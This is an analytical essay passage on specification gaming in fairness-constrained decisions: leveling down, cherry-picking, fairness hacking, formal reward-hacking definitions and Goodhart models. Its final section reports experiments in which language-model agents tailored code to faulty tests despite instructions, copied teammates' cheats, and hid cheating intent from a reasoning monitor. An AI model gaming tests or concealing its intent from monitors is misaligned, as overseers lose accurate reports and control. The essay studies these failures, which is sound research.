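| Selective reporting | A person | Which measures and groups to report |

In leveling down, the solver makes use of freedom that the author didn't mean to give it and could remove by setting a minimum.

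With cherry-picking under predictive parity, the best-scoring solution is itself perverse, so a more thorough search makes the lender more likely to find it. In the earlier example with 3,000 people in B, a search limited to ordinary thresholds would accept the strongest candidates first, while a search over all rules gets a higher score by rejecting the best members of A. Krakovna and colleagues similarly warn that a very good algorithm may find an intricate, unintended solution that a poorer one would miss.

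But a more limited optimizer isn't always safer. The lender who had to apply one threshold to everybody accepted no one, while separate thresholds would have doubled B's acceptance rate. Manheim and Garrabrant say that the importance of Goodhart effects depends on how much power goes into optimizing the measure. In these two examples, the set of rules the optimizer can choose from matters more.

A person who exploits a measure understands what it is for. The university in Favier and Calders' example knows that the law is supposed to help women, and it admits women who will drop out so that it can comply while giving up as little as possible. If a regulator closed that loophole, the university would presumably look for another. Yet an optimizer with a suitable objective could select the same women, so an auditor who saw only the decisions couldn't tell whether they came from bad faith or from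 an optimizer maximizing its objective.

People can also leave the decisions alone and manipulate the report. In *Fairness Hacking*, Meding and Hagendorff (2023) describe how an investigator can add or drop attributes such as age or sex until a chosen measure gives the desired result, or try many measures and publish only a favorable one. Their test on American medical survey data included 134 attributes. At the usual 5% significance level, about seven would appear to show discrimination by chance even if there were none, and a dishonest investigator could choose among them. Meding and Hagendorff call the dispute over COMPAS arguably the most famous case of fairness hacking, but say they cannot claim either side did it on purpose. Without evidence of intent, the dispute is a better example of two measures that conflict.

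### Did anyone game anything?

One view is that this isn't specification gaming, because the solver solved the problem it was given. The lender asked for the most accurate decisions with equal acceptance rates and got them. On this view, if the lender dislikes the result, it gave the wrong instructions.

Krakovna and colleagues accept much of this reasoning. They attribute specification gaming to a misspecified task rather than a flawed learning algorithm. They even consider it a good sign when researchers only want to know how well an algorithm can maximize a score, because the algorithm has found a new way to do so.

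This view would rule out every case of specification gaming, because they all involve following the literal objective. The robot arm in the Lego example did exactly what its designers rewarded, so it wouldn't count as gaming either, and the term would no longer apply to the cases researchers invented it for.

The usual definitions of specification gaming don't require the optimizer to have intent or intelligence. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) defines it as an action that a model's developers or users did not intend and that scores highly on the evaluation. A threshold search can meet both conditions.

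*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behavior by AI systems. It separates systems that exploit a flawed reward from systems that break a constraint their designers never stated, but acknowledges that its categories overlap. Leveling down could go in either category, since one can say that the objective wrongly ignored the harm to A or that the developer forgot to state a rule against needless losses.

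A better reason for doubt is that the definitions depend on what the specification's writer intended, and people who write fairness constraints seldom state their intentions. Mittelstadt and colleagues say that leveling down conflicts with the "presumptive aim" of fairness research, which is to improve outcomes for disadvantaged groups. By calling this aim "presumptive", they acknowledge that they are inferring it. Someone who values equality for its own sake could consider the constraint at least partly successful when A falls to B's level.

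Whether the random mistakes under equalized odds count as gaming depends on why the constraint was adopted. Hardt and colleagues defended them as an incentive to collect better data, so the result isn't gaming by their standards. It could be gaming for a hospital that adopted the constraint to find more disease and didn't realize the hospital would miss cases it used to catch.

Whether an unexpected solution is gaming or a welcome surprise also depends on the designer's intentions. Krakovna and colleagues compare the flipped Lego block with Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that astonished experts and helped it win. They place both on a spectrum and say there is no objective way to tell such solutions apart. Fairness constraints also produce welcome results, as in the original predictive parity example, where the most accurate solution gave B 15 more places and took none from A.

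By the standard definition, leveling down is specification gaming whenever the constraint was meant to help the worse-off group. The term describes a mismatch between a specification and its purpose, and doesn't imply that the optimizer had a strategy.

### Can a formal test settle it?

Mathematical definitions replace the author's intention with a "true reward", a number that measures what the author wants, and compare it with the "proxy" that the system optimizes. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if increasing its expected value can never decrease the expected true reward. The gap between groups fails this test. In the running example, lowering A's rate to 20% closes the gap but makes the decisions less accurate.

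Skalse and colleagues also prove that, when all randomized policies are available, a proxy can be unhackable only if it or the true reward is constant. The proof assumes that rewards add up over individual decisions. An absolute gap between groups does not, so the theorem doesn't apply directly, although their definition of hackability does.

By this definition almost every useful proxy is hackable. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that a better one should exclude proxies that have nothing to do with the goal and set a level of true reward below which hacking has occurred. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) writes the resulting condition as

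$$J_r(\pi^*_{\tilde r}) < J_r(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $J_r$ is the expected true reward, $\pi^*_{\tilde r}$ is the policy that maximizes the proxy, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference policy, such as the one already in use. Hacking means that optimizing the proxy leaves the author worse off than not optimizing it.

Suppose the proxy is the gap alone and the reference policy is the lender's unconstrained rule. The three solutions below all have zero gap, so each is optimal for the proxy.

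| Solution | Correct decisions | People accepted from B | People accepted in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint (reference) | 474 | 60 | 240 |
| Both groups at 40% | 450 | 120 | 240 |
| Both groups at 20% | 414 | 60 | 120 |
| Accept no one | 318 | 0 | 0 |

All three solutions count as hacking if the true goal is accuracy, but if the goal is to lend to more people in B, only the solution that accepts no one counts. Lowering A's acceptance rate to 20% does not count under that goal, because B's total stays at 60 and the condition requires it to fall. The condition therefore misses the purest form of leveling down unless the true goal includes A's welfare.

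The definition also requires the proxy to be correlated with the true reward under the reference policy. This is hard to check for a fairness constraint, because a gap between groups can't be measured on a single decision. The definition makes the dispute more precise, but someone still has to specify what the constraint was meant to achieve.

### Are fairness measures especially exposed?

Weerts and colleagues argue that fairness measures are particularly sensitive to Goodhart's law. In their view, anyone who optimizes under a fairness constraint must assume that, contrary to the law, the measure remains good after it becomes a target. They doubt this because fairness measures simplify complicated ideas about equality and discrimination, and an optimizer doesn't account for whatever the simplification leaves out.

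One of their examples concerns a disease that is equally common in two groups but harder to detect in one, whose members more often have no symptoms. Equal diagnosis rates are a reasonable sign that doctors are finding the disease equally well in both groups. But if a developer enforces equal rates, the system has to diagnose more people in the group with fewer symptoms, without evidence about which of them are ill. Some people who don't have the disease will then suffer the treatment's severe side effects.

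The example shows that a good measure can work badly as a constraint. It doesn't show that fairness measures are more prone to this than other measures, such as school test scores or hospital waiting times, because Weerts and colleagues don't compare them. There is reason to suspect they are, though, because a gap between groups can close at any level of performance, whereas a school's test scores have to rise before it can claim success.

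In *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence*, Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2024) coined the term "specification overfitting" for when a system improves on an added measure, such as fairness or robustness, but gets worse at its main task or on other measures. They distinguish this from choosing the wrong main objective. The distinction suits fairness constraints because the lender's wish for accurate decisions was reasonable in itself.

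A review of 74 influential papers published between 2018 and mid-2023 that measured such additional requirements found that 62 tried to improve the measure, but only 48 checked how the attempt affected other measures. Fifty-nine of the 74 gave no advice on how developers should use the measure.

Specification overfitting is too broad a test for leveling down. The 40% minimum acceptance rate lowers accuracy slightly, so it would count as overfitting even though B gains and A loses nothing. The test can also miss real damage if developers look only at overall accuracy, which Roth and colleagues warn may barely change when a system improves slightly on common cases and gets much worse on rare ones.

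They also see a legal risk. They read the European Union's AI Act as assuming that every requirement has an accurate measure and that changing a system to satisfy the measure won't harm its overall performance. The Act presumes that systems meeting official technical standards comply with the related requirements, unless someone shows otherwise. If a standard set only a maximum gap between groups, a company could level down and still be presumed compliant.

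### When is a Goodhart effect harmless?

Optimizing an imperfect measure doesn't always end badly. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, write the measure as

$$M = G + \xi$$

where $G$ is the true goal and $\xi$ is the discrepancy between the two. They represent optimization by looking only at cases in which $M$ exceeds some value $m$, then raising $m$ toward its limit. There is no adversary in the model.

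| Effect | What happens as the measure approaches its limit |
|---|---|
| None | The measure stays informative and the goal reaches its maximum |
| Benign | The measure stops being informative, but the goal still reaches its maximum |
| Weak | The goal stays below its maximum |
| Strong | The goal falls to its minimum |

If the goal $G$ and the discrepancy $\xi$ follow a joint normal distribution and $G$ varies more than $\xi$, the effect is benign. For example, if the two are independent and $G$ has four times the variance of $\xi$, the expected value of $G$ is about $0.8m$ when the measure $M$ equals a large value $m$. The correlation between $G$ and $M$ weakens among the selected cases, but choosing a high $M$ still produces a high $G$.

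The effect is strong in another case they study, where very large discrepancies are fairly common and tend to occur when the goal is low. The expected goal shrinks in proportion to $1/m^{b-1}$, where a larger $b$ means extreme discrepancies are rarer. With $b$ equal to 3, doubling $m$ cuts the expected goal to about a quarter. A larger $b$ makes the expected goal fall faster, the opposite of what earlier work found when the goal and the discrepancy were independent.

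These results show that pressure on a measure can be enough to ruin it, even when the optimizer isn't sophisticated. They are less helpful for predicting leveling down. If the goal is a high acceptance rate for B, the lender can close the gap and produce either the best result or the worst. The outcome depends on the rest of the lender's objective, which this model does not include.

### What does weakness change?

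Because the optimizer is simple, people can work out many of its failures in advance. Zeng and colleagues' formula gives the most accurate thresholds under demographic parity, so a lender can see, before it rejects anyone, that A's acceptance rate will fall. The theorems on cherry-picking likewise identify constraints that never require it. By contrast, Krakovna and colleagues had to collect their examples from experiments in which agents surprised their designers.

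This advantage is limited because the proofs assume that the lender knows everyone's true probability of being qualified, and they cover the mathematical problem but not the software. For example, a program labeled every student at an Ontario college as likely to fail, which nobody would have predicted from the definition of equal opportunity.

A threshold search also conceals nothing. It produces two numbers that anyone with access can read, and it runs the same way whether or not an auditor is watching. Leveling down can still go unnoticed when developers report only the gap or companies keep their systems secret, but in those cases people are responsible for hiding it.

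Repairs are more dependable too. If a developer adds a minimum acceptance rate as a strict constraint, any solution the solver returns will satisfy it, though the solver may still exploit something else the developer forgot.

### What happens with capable agents?

Written rules don't bind AI agents in the same way. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which 20,111 agents worked on programming problems. Each problem typically included one faulty test that every correct program would fail. Agents had instructions not to tailor code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task as specified.

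When agents using one of OpenAI's models worked alone, 7% broke the rule. In teams, 94% of the agents that had seen the system accept a teammate's cheat broke it, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

A lender's solver levels down because its constraints don't rule that out, while these agents cheated despite an explicit prohibition. Their behavior also depended on what they were told the system would accept, which could not change the result of a threshold search. In one experiment, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated after seeing a sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. In a comparison group without that sentence, 4 of 68 cheated.

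Strong optimization also makes concealment possible. Vaid cites 2025 work by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor read a model's written reasoning and training penalized signs of cheating. When optimization was strong, models kept cheating, but their reasoning no longer revealed the intention.

The comparison can't show that greater capability causes more gaming. All of Vaid's agents were language models, and the one that never cheated was also highly capable, so differences in training may matter more than capability. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested the effect of training more directly by comparing four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning that taught them to reason. The rate of specification gaming rose by 32% to 170%. Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, since some of the models couldn't get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat before this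 training.

Vaid's percentages can't be compared with the results for fairness constraints either. They give the share of agents that broke a rule in one kind of programming task, usually after the researcher had planted the first cheat. A threshold search has no comparable rate because it always gives the same answer for the same data.

These experiments also did not test an agent told to satisfy a fairness constraint. A capable agent might level down and describe the result as a success. Unlike a threshold search, it might also notice that rejecting 60 members of A helps nobody and ask the lender what the constraint is for, much as Claude reported the faulty test.
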